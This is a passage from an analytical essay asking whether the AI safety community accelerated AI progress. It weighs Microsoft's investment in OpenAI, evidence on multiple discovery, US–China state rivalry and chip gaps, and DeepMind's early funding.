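At first Microsoft wanted OpenAI mainly as a customer for Azure, its cloud computing business. In 2016 it agreed to donate $50 million of computing over three years, partly to win a well-known customer from Amazon. The next year OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, found that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI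 and seeing no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Microsoft could have paid for far more than OpenAI was asking, but for about two years its executives saw no reason to spend the money.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was one of the skeptics, but by June 2019 he had changed his mind. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates, Scott (2019) admitted that it had been a mistake to dismiss the leading labs while they were competing at games. The labs had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT, even though it could follow Google's design. Google had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott could see the results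 in Google's search answers and in Gmail's automatic completion of sentences. He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal. The US antitrust case against Google later made the email public, and Confino (2024), writing in Fortune, credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

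The email supports the defense on one important point, because Scott could have written a version of it in a world with no AI safety community. His alarm came mostly from BERT, and Google Brain would very likely have built something like BERT without DeepMind or OpenAI. Microsoft also had an ordinary commercial reason to respond, since Bing competes with Google's search engine.

Yet Scott also named OpenAI and DeepMind, alongside Google Brain, as the places whose ambition was driving the design of chips, networks and data centers. Critics cite two of these three labs when they blame the community for speeding up AI. Nadella and Scott responded by funding one of those two, OpenAI. Nadella later testified that they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. Luan, who attended the final pitch, showed Nadella, Scott and Hood a version of GPT-2 and let them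 type in whatever they liked.

Without OpenAI, Microsoft would probably have followed Gates, who wanted the company to "just do our own". Its in-house researchers were better placed than Scott feared, since they announced Turing-NLG only eight months after his email. But he also described Microsoft's deep learning teams as very small and said managers had limited their ambitions. If Microsoft had built a program to catch up with BERT, its first goal would have been better search results. It is hard to see why Microsoft would have jumped to a model of GPT-3's size within a year, when even Google had not.

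By the summer of 2022, Microsoft was negotiating to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had tied the money to a target of $100 million in revenue. So Microsoft was willing to spend billions before ChatGPT excited the public, but it was willing to spend them on OpenAI specifically, after watching its models improve for three years.

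### Meta and Baidu

Meta had a large AI laboratory that did not draw on the community's ideas. In 2020 Gwern judged Meta uninterested in scaling, and OPT-175B, its best-known large language model before ChatGPT, supports this judgment. Cottier and colleagues describe OPT-175B as an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta published it in May 2022, two years after GPT-3 and with the same number of parameters.

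Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early study of scaling in 2017, so the idea was available to a rich company outside the community. Yet Baidu did not build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Gwern suspected that Chinese companies had so much easy money available in surveillance and online shopping that they neglected other kinds of AI.

### Would they have chosen language models?

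The critic who doubts that Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models is arguing more generally that how technology develops depends on what companies choose to work on, and that those choices reflect the goals of the people who founded and run them. The two companies could have left large language models as a minor research topic while they spent their AI budgets on ranking posts, placing advertisements and recognizing faces.

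The best reply is that this objection leaves out Google. Google's main business is understanding what people type, and it also runs translation, email and a voice assistant. These gave it a reason to improve its language models every year, and it did. Microsoft had similar reasons because of Bing and its office software, and Scott's email shows that its managers noticed when Google pulled ahead. The objection is much stronger for Facebook.

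But the products that gave these companies a reason to work on language didn't require a very large model that writes. BERT predicts missing words in a passage, which is useful for interpreting a search query, and a search engine that handles billions of queries a day needs models that take little compute to run. A chatbot that answers questions directly might take visitors away from the pages where Google sells advertisements. So the reply shows that these companies would have kept improving language models, but not when they would have bet on one a hundred times larger with no product in mind. Shazeer wanted to make that bet at Google, but the people who controlled the chips did not.

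### How much of the money would have come anyway?

Measured in dollars, the large technology companies would have paid for nearly all of it anyway. By November 2022 Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $3 billion in OpenAI over several years. That is less than 5% of what the four companies spent on capital goods in 2019, and most of that spending went to cloud computing, advertising, search and Amazon's warehouses. These businesses would have grown in any case. Google would have kept buying TPUs and hiring machine-learning researchers, though perhaps not for a laboratory like DeepMind.

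Dollars are a poor measure, though, because the most important training runs cost so little. Judging by the record, Google and Microsoft would have paid for language models of up to about 20 billion parameters on nearly the same schedule. All the larger ones they trained came after GPT-3. Of these, Google's LaMDA is the most likely to have been built without OpenAI's example, since its team had its own reasons to build it. It eventually reached 137 billion parameters, and Google presented it a year after GPT-3. If OpenAI's example saved that team another year of arguing for chips, then without it Google would have built a model of this size in about 2022, two years after OpenAI did. The one-year delay is a guess, and it depends on how soon someone else would have produced evidence good enough to persuade Google's managers.

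## Would other researchers have found the same ideas?

Google trained its largest language models after OpenAI had shown that such models worked. How long Google would have waited without OpenAI depends partly on how soon other researchers would have produced the same evidence. People who use the overdetermination defense expect a short wait, because scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time.

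### Discoveries made twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four observers, including Galileo, discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

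The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one researcher, were the normal pattern in science. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes the boldest version of this claim, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and those made only once need special explanation. The physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished that others later rediscovered. Many more multiples never enter the record. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, described dropping a set of questions when he saw that other authors had begun to follow the same line.

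Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. By the late 2010s, AI had the knowledge and tools. Critics of the AI safety community say the community supplied much of the attention to AGI, so Merton's conditions can't settle the dispute without evidence about who else was paying attention.

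Barnett and colleagues extend the argument to all technology. They describe inventions as a tree in which each one depends on earlier ones, and say that people discover this tree rather than design it. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and British and German engineers ran the first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Even societies with no contact converged. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, street grids, currency and tax collectors.

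But Barnett and colleagues also write that people who resist a technology can delay it, and that the real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to do so. They are claiming that automation will arrive eventually, which the community's critics can accept.

### How often it happens

A list of simultaneous discoveries shows that they happen, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure their frequency. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project, from which Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its model of a protein in a shared database before publication, more than one team had worked independently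 on about 2.9% of proteins. Patents show far less duplication. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents it granted on applications from roughly that period.

If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. Clancy doesn't think important ideas are this likely to go unpublished. Proteins that looked likely to attract many citations also attracted many more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years falls to 12%.

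That would make the idea very likely to turn up, but the average wait would still be about ten years. An average wait of one year would require a chance of about 63% a year. Deep learning was much more crowded than most fields, so its main ideas may well have come close to that. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) found that AI accounted for 20% of all papers posted in the first half of 2020 to arXiv, where researchers share papers before formal publication. Of the AI papers in the study's data, 60% were from after 2018.

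Still, having many researchers in a field doesn't guarantee that someone else would have found an idea. Clancy concludes that an idea is likely to have a backup discoverer if people can see beforehand that it will matter, and much less likely if its importance becomes clear only afterward. Everyone in the field could see that better image recognition was a goal, but most managers at Google Brain and DeepMind doubted that spending millions of dollars on a larger language model would lead anywhere.

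*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, cites a study of patent disputes in which both parties could prove that they had working models within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. The study can't show that short waits are typical, because a dispute arises only when two inventors are already close together in time. An invention whose runner-up was ten years behind would not have entered the sample.

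### What chance alone would produce

Multiple independent discoveries of the same idea can be common even when many possible discoveries are missed. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for an apple on a tree that holds a thousand. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several, and many with none.

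If people search independently and every discovery is equally easy to find, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counting rare, independent events. When the average number of discoverers is *μ*, the probability that a discovery has exactly *k* of them is

P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, the probability that nobody makes a given discovery is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The probability of exactly one discoverer is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Price compared this distribution with 264 multiples that Merton had collected. For a thousand possible discoveries, the formula predicts 184 with two discoverers and 61 with three, and Merton's collection had 179 and 51.

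The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several such lists into 1,546 cases and again found that a Poisson curve fitted them. Kelly takes this as support for inevitability, because the curve suggests that who finds what is largely a matter of luck. But the curve also covers discoveries that nobody made, which historians can't list, so the lists show only part of the distribution.

| Average number of discoverers | No discoverer | One | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
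|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

With an average of one, 42% of the discoveries people make are multiples. A historian could collect many examples and conclude that science is highly redundant, even though researchers missed more than a third of the discoveries possible in that period. The top row roughly matches the 3% rate in Clancy's studies. If the model is right, researchers in those fields missed nearly everything they could have found at the time.

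Some problems are more popular than others, which widens the gap. Suppose half of all possible discoveries attract 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half attract 0.1. The overall average is still one, but the share with no discoverer rises to 53% and the share with two or more rises to 29%.

This should reassure a defender about the popular half, where only 15% of ideas go unfound. The average also rises as a field grows, and the table shows how quickly the share of missed ideas then falls. But the model covers a fixed period. If that period is ten years, even an idea that someone was nearly certain to find could have come at the start or the end of it, and the dispute is about that difference in timing.

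### Technologies that had to wait

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago lists technologies that people could have used much sooner than they did. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but built no carts. The Romans had an unusually durable concrete that nobody could reproduce for almost two thousand years. Drago says that if a defender of inevitability answers that wheels and good concrete arrived eventually, the theory has become unfalsifiable, because no delay could count against it.

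Other critics point to silk-making, which China kept from spreading westward for centuries although foreigners badly wanted to learn it. They also mention movable type, which the Chinese had long before Gutenberg, though it was much less useful for a script with thousands of characters.

These examples come from times when news traveled slowly and no company ran a research laboratory. Solar and nuclear power, which critics of the groundwater argument cite, are more like AI, since engineers already knew how to build both when they stalled. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power had cheap substitutes, such as coal and gas. They think efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers a large and immediate advantage that nothing else can match, as nuclear weapons did. Drago objects that this is narrower than their original claim, which was that inventions appear soon after they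 become possible, whatever the advantage.

The narrower claim is more plausible, but it doesn't cover the period when the community is supposed to have mattered most. The language models of 2019 gave nobody an overwhelming advantage. They improved search results and finished sentences in emails, and Google had cheaper ways to do both. A company that ignored the idea of making them a hundred times larger would have lost very little for several years, and by Barnett and colleagues' own reasoning, that is when a technology is easiest to neglect.

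Drago goes too far in the other direction, concluding that individual choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Drago's examples are Google publishing the transformer, wealthy donors funding OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI releasing ChatGPT. These were real choices, but each would have to have saved many years for the total to reach decades, and Google and Microsoft were already enlarging their own language models.

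Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about where AI is heading depend more on people's views of history than on technical facts. They add that belief in AI's power to transform society creates pressure to get there first. Kelly similarly remarks that inventors rush their work out as though someone else were about to have the same idea. So some results may have appeared close together because people expected competition. Researchers who thought AGI was a century away had no such reason to hurry.

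### Did the second group already know?

Two groups reaching the same result is evidence of redundancy only if the later group didn't learn from the earlier one. Nuclear research under wartime secrecy is an unusually clean case. Kelly cites the historian Spencer Weart, who found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived the formula for calculating when a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. Four treated it as mere theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. The formula was therefore much easier to replace than a team that would act on it.

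Some deep learning ideas were discovered independently more than once. One example is backpropagation, which works out how each parameter in a neural network should change to reduce the error. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, described the general procedure in 1970, and Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in the early 1980s. David Parker and Yann LeCun published versions in 1985, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. These groups worked largely without knowledge of one another, so the method would have existed without any one of them.

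Yet although researchers found the method several times, it did not produce useful AI for decades. Klinger and colleagues point out that many of deep learning's main concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but that researchers could not apply them at scale until suitable hardware, software and data became available in the 2010s. This favors the defense, because the AI safety community didn't provide what was missing.

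The vision networks that came before AlexNet are a mixed case. Hinton's group in Toronto and the Swiss AI Lab both turned to GPUs before the end of 2010, apparently because the chips were fast and cheap. In 2011 the Swiss team won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a network trained on GPUs. The Toronto students knew about the Swiss results by the time they published AlexNet, and they compared their design with the earlier one. But Toronto had started its own work in 2009, and the Swiss didn't need Toronto to continue theirs, so if either group had stopped, the other could probably have taken its place.

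The case for independent discovery is much weaker for scaling. Baidu researchers reported in December 2017 that neural networks' errors fall along a predictable curve as training data grows, in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. OpenAI researchers published their own study of language models in January 2020, adding a detailed account of how performance depends on model size and compute. They cited the Baidu study, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had worked at Baidu.

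OpenAI therefore did not discover scaling independently. This partly supports the defense, because Baidu, a company outside the community, published a central result more than two years before OpenAI did. But Baidu then did little with it, while OpenAI went on to train GPT-3. As with the nuclear formula, someone else was more likely to find the result than to act on it.

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 came much closer together. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by rewarding correct solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The company published graphs showing that accuracy improved with more training and more computing time per answer, but kept the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and explained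 its training method. Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models by the end of February.

DeepSeek had done some of the work before it could have learned anything from o1. In February 2024 it published the training algorithm that it later used for R1, along with results on mathematics problems. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had found some of the core ideas independently. OpenAI kept the recipe secret, but its release of o1 in September resolved the largest uncertainty, which was whether the approach would work if DeepSeek spent enough on it.

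The rows in the earlier calculation differed because of that uncertainty. If five groups each have a 5% chance of acting in a given year, the first takes 4.4 years on average. If its success raises the chance for each of the other four to 30%, the next follows about 1.3 years later on average. Anyone who looks only at the period after the first success will conclude that the groups were always that quick.

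### Fast followers

Developers have become very good at catching up with the leaders. Some companies publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best such model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

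Defenders can't use the three-month lag to estimate how little the leader matters, because followers can copy discoveries that they might have taken much longer to make themselves. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its former staff, and train on answers from its models. Even without any of these, it knows what is possible and roughly how much compute the leader needed. If every leading model had come out two years later, the followers' models could also have come out two years later, and the lag would still be three months.

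The short lag shows that removing one leading company today would probably delay the field only a little, provided others are working at the same level. It is much weaker evidence about 2020, when no other organization had yet passed even Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

Fast copying also makes the accusation more serious in one respect, because a group that goes first can speed up the whole field when rivals need only months to reproduce each advance. If rivals had needed ten years, the group would have sped up mainly its own work.

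### One large idea and many small ones

People in the community contributed only some of the ideas, so the defense doesn't have to show that other researchers would have found every one. Google researchers invented the transformer, and nobody seriously argues that warnings about superintelligence led them to it. It would have been available in 2017 without those warnings.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) shows how much the transformer mattered. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together with other improvements described in the literature, these explained less than a 100-fold gain. They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's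 advantage over LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, kept growing as compute increased. With that effect included, they could account for an almost 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

The largest improvement came from outside the community, which helps the defense. But the dependence on scale weakens the earlier estimate that a developer with GPT-3's budget could have matched GPT-4 in about 2025. If much of the improvement appears only in larger training runs, a developer who never pays for them gets less of it. Researchers might also have been slower to notice how good the transformer was, because its lead is modest on small models.

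### A different route

The argument from multiple discovery also depends on whether other researchers would have been working on the same topics. Klinger and colleagues analyzed the topics of AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020 and found that their diversity had stagnated in recent years, although the number of papers grew rapidly. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research and was more influential. Companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

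Klinger and colleagues compare deep learning to the nuclear reactor cooled by ordinary water. Early military demand favored that design, and the industry kept using it although it was less suitable for civilian power than other designs. Deep learning was similarly lucky that chips made for video games suited it. Its success then attracted investment in more data and better hardware, which made the alternatives look worse.

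The narrowing began before ChatGPT, and large technology companies and hardware did more to cause it than the AI safety community did. It also put many researchers on the same path, which makes it more likely that someone else would have taken the next obvious step. But these researchers also share beliefs. If ten laboratories all think giant language models are a waste of chips, they are hardly more likely to develop them than one laboratory with that belief.

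Without the early bets on language models, more of these researchers might have stayed with game-playing agents or smaller models for particular tasks. Some of that work would have been useful for AGI, but there is no reason to think it would have reached the same point in the same year. The growth of the field made the individual techniques highly replaceable, but it gives much less assurance that somebody would soon have combined them into one very large and expensive language model.

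## Would competition between states have forced the pace?

Google's managers hesitated to train a giant language model partly because they had no product in mind for it. Governments can pay for things that have no customers, as the United States did with the atomic bomb and the moon landings for the sake of security and prestige. A defender can argue that the United States or China would have paid for powerful AI for the same reasons. But to keep progress on schedule without the AI safety community, a government would have had to want the right kind of AI before the frontier labs had shown what was possible, and been able to build it.

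### What governments paid

Governments had tried to advance AI before. Between 1982 and 1992, Japan spent about $850 million on a "fifth generation" computer that was supposed to reason and understand speech, but the project ended without a major breakthrough.

By the time deep learning took off, companies were setting the pace of AI development. Spending figures are patchy because governments often count robots and factory automation as AI. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reports that a Chinese state fund gave RMB 2.78 billion, about $400 million, to smart manufacturing in 2016. Private investors put $4.5 billion into Chinese AI in the five years to 2017, according to Newsweek (2019).

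Chinese officials began announcing much larger sums in 2017. The government had pledged about $15 billion by that spring, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, and Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund. But in October the e-commerce company Alibaba announced $15 billion of its own for research on AI and related subjects, including quantum computing. In the United States, the Defense Department requested about $800 million for AI in 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Microsoft had invested more than that in OpenAI two years earlier.

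The Pentagon's budget request for AI reached $1.8 billion in 2024. The four large American technology companies expect to spend at least $720 billion on capital goods in 2026, 400 times as much, though not all of it is for AI. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has come close to paying for the boom. If state rivalry forced the pace, it did so mainly by changing what companies wanted to do or were free to do.

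### Did AlphaGo prompt China's plan?

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Many accounts attribute the plan to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. If these accounts are right, DeepMind, one of the labs whose blame is in dispute, helped start the rivalry that supposedly would have sped up AI without those labs.

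The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls the Ke Jie match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race. Harvard's Belfer Center uses the same phrase for the Lee Sedol match a year earlier. Much of the evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government and spoken to The New York Times. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, written the week the plan came out, attributes the claim to them, and Ding relies on them too.

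The Ke Jie match came too late to have started work on China's 2017 AI plan. On September 1, 2016, Chinese experts held their first meeting on a national AI strategy for 2030, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The research topics they chose, such as "cross-media" reasoning and group intelligence, reappear in the plan. In February 2017, three months before Ke Jie lost, the government added AI to its list of national megaprojects, which come with substantial funding.

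The Lee Sedol match fits the dates much better. More than 280 million people in China watched it. Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" had their biggest spike of 2016 right afterward, and in April military researchers held a workshop on what the result meant for command and decision-making. The experts began work on the strategy less than six months after the match.

The strongest doubts come from Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. According to a count Zeng cites, 14 provinces had issued 20 AI plans by the end of 2016, 11 of them in 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Zeng argues that the national plan mostly upgraded what provinces were already doing, and that the provinces wanted growth and subsidies, with global geopolitics "largely irrelevant" to them. The central government had also included AI in its policies on the internet and high-tech manufacturing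 in 2015, before the match.

American policy is another possible explanation. Ding notes that the Chinese military increased its investment in AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, and that some analysts saw similarities between the 2017 plan and three reports on AI that the Obama administration had begun publishing in October 2016. The plan itself, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), calls AI a new focus of international competition and says that the main developed countries are issuing AI strategies.

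Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, take a position between the two camps. They find that before 2016 Chinese policy treated AI as one useful technology among many, and that AlphaGo's victory "contributed to an increase in focus". Their account seems the best reading of the record. So many provinces were already involved that China would probably have adopted a national AI plan by 2021, when its next Five-Year Plan was due, even without AlphaGo. The victory probably made the plan earlier and more ambitious.

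A defender might welcome Zeng's evidence, since it makes Chinese policy less dependent on DeepMind. But the policies that depended least on DeepMind were also the least concerned with AGI. Guangdong's plan of February 2016, one of Zeng's examples, was about manufacturing. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, wrote that even the national plan was "not a moonshot". They described a long wish list that the science ministry had promoted partly to stay relevant, and they expected private companies to lead the work. A government with those aims would have bought a lot of face recognition and factory automation, but it had no particular reason to pay for a giant language model.

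### How the rivalry reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China began when China published its 2017 plan, according to Transformer. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* records that Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, cited the plan that November when he told Americans to "get our act together as a country". His company owned DeepMind, whose program had already helped to alarm Chinese officials.

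OpenAI appealed to the same fear in 2017, when Sam Altman asked for billions of dollars in government money and warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that OpenAI could not otherwise match. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch. OpenAI got billions from Microsoft instead. This is about the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether the US government would have funded AGI before language models were proven.

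Official interest grew after GPT-3. In 2021 a national commission that Schmidt chaired called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. So Washington already considered AI strategically important, but according to Transformer, senior officials' concern about AGI itself grew after ChatGPT's release.

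People close to the AI safety community helped shape this policy. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whom Transformer connects with the export controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two research organizations that influenced the administration's thinking, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, had funding from Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, publicly argued for stricter controls. Without the community, Washington might have worried less about AGI, which would weaken the defense because American rivalry with China would have been a less reliable backup cause. But China might also have had more chips, which would strengthen the defense because Chinese companies would have been better able to compete.

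The rivalry had a more obvious effect in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 on the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. Later that year the administration published an AI Action Plan that aimed for "global dominance" and called for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centers. Companies had also used China as an argument against rules they disliked, as opponents of a California safety bill did in 2024.

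Chinese policy still looks quite different. Beijing's "AI+" initiative aims to spread AI through the economy, and its text does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention it, but only to say that China will explore its "development paths". Transformer also points out that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Washington seems to be racing China, but the Chinese government has not clearly entered the same race, although several Chinese companies have.

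### Could China have set the pace?

The best test is the period from July 2017 to October 2022, when China had a national plan and rich technology companies and did not yet face broad American restrictions on AI chips. Baidu had published its study of scaling, yet no Chinese company trained a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did.

Since 2022 the main obstacle has been hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centers, a site in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, or about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

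We can convert this gap into time. If the largest site limits the largest training run, and frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, then a developer with 7% of the leader's capacity is behind by

ln(1 / 0.07) / ln 5 = 2.66 / 1.61 ≈ 1.65 years,

or about 20 months. But the same data center would be more than adequate for repeating older work. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could supply the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4 in about a week. Networking and software problems would make a real run slower, but China clearly has the hardware to reproduce what American labs did in 2022. It is much less able to go first with the largest models of 2026.

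The supply of new chips is even more unequal. AI chips need fast, high-bandwidth memory to keep their processors supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for an overall advantage in computing power of about 200 to 1. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to nine times, which would still leave an overall advantage of about 100 to 1.

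China can also buy American chips when the US government allows it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. China's speed therefore depends heavily on American decisions, and its present weakness isn't a reliable guide to what it would have done if the United States had never restricted sales.

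Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than you would expect from their hardware, and the best open-weight one is only about three months behind. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some tests while using far less computing power, according to DW.

One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using it to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the White House made a similar accusation against Moonshot but defended open-weight models in general.

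An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and American officials who want tougher controls have a reason to exaggerate its importance. But the defense doesn't depend on whether distillation is legitimate. It requires a stronger model to learn from, so to the extent that Chinese labs rely on distillation, they could not have kept the same pace without American labs ahead of them. DeepSeek's own research on reasoning, some of it from before OpenAI released o1, shows that Chinese labs don't rely on it for everything.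 American companies now borrow from China as well. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on one of Moonshot's open models.

If the American frontier labs had closed in 2025, Chinese companies would probably have kept improving their models, though more slowly, with fewer chips and no American labs to follow. The American government would also have had strong reasons to help someone restart the work. State rivalry is therefore good evidence for the defense from 2023 onward, especially since R1. The evidence is weak for 2017 to 2022, because both governments talked about an AI race but neither paid for large language models until companies had shown that they worked. Before 2017, there is almost none. The founding of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, and the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and even ChatGPT, all came before state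 rivalry could be relied on to keep AI development going without the companies leading it.

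## Did the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic change the timing?

DeepMind opened in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. People in the AI safety community helped all three with money, introductions or staff before governments were willing to pay for AGI. How much each lab changed the timing depends on how soon somebody else would have backed the same people or made the same bets.

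### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind when very few people would pay for research on AGI. Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog, quotes Hassabis saying that finding the first money was "very hard". The company had no product, and almost every investor he approached said no. Gwern remarks that in 2010 everyone who believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room.

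Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders reach Peter Thiel, an investor who was also funding Yudkowsky's work. Hagey describes that connection, and Yudkowsky's influence on one of the co-founders, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted with Thiel's money. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had prepared for the conversation for a year and began by talking about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

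Salon blames Jaan Tallinn for helping to start the race to AGI. Tallinn has written that his fund skipped DeepMind's first funding round, invested in the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. It is hard to call his role crucial based on the money alone.

By 2014 several much richer buyers wanted DeepMind. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, says Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind, and Facebook offered more than Google did. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

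DeepMind therefore depended on Thiel for only two or three years. Its founders spent a year preparing to talk to him, so they would probably have kept looking for an investor if they had never met him, and the search would have been much easier after AlexNet's success in 2012. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, DeepMind might have started in earnest around 2012 or 2013.

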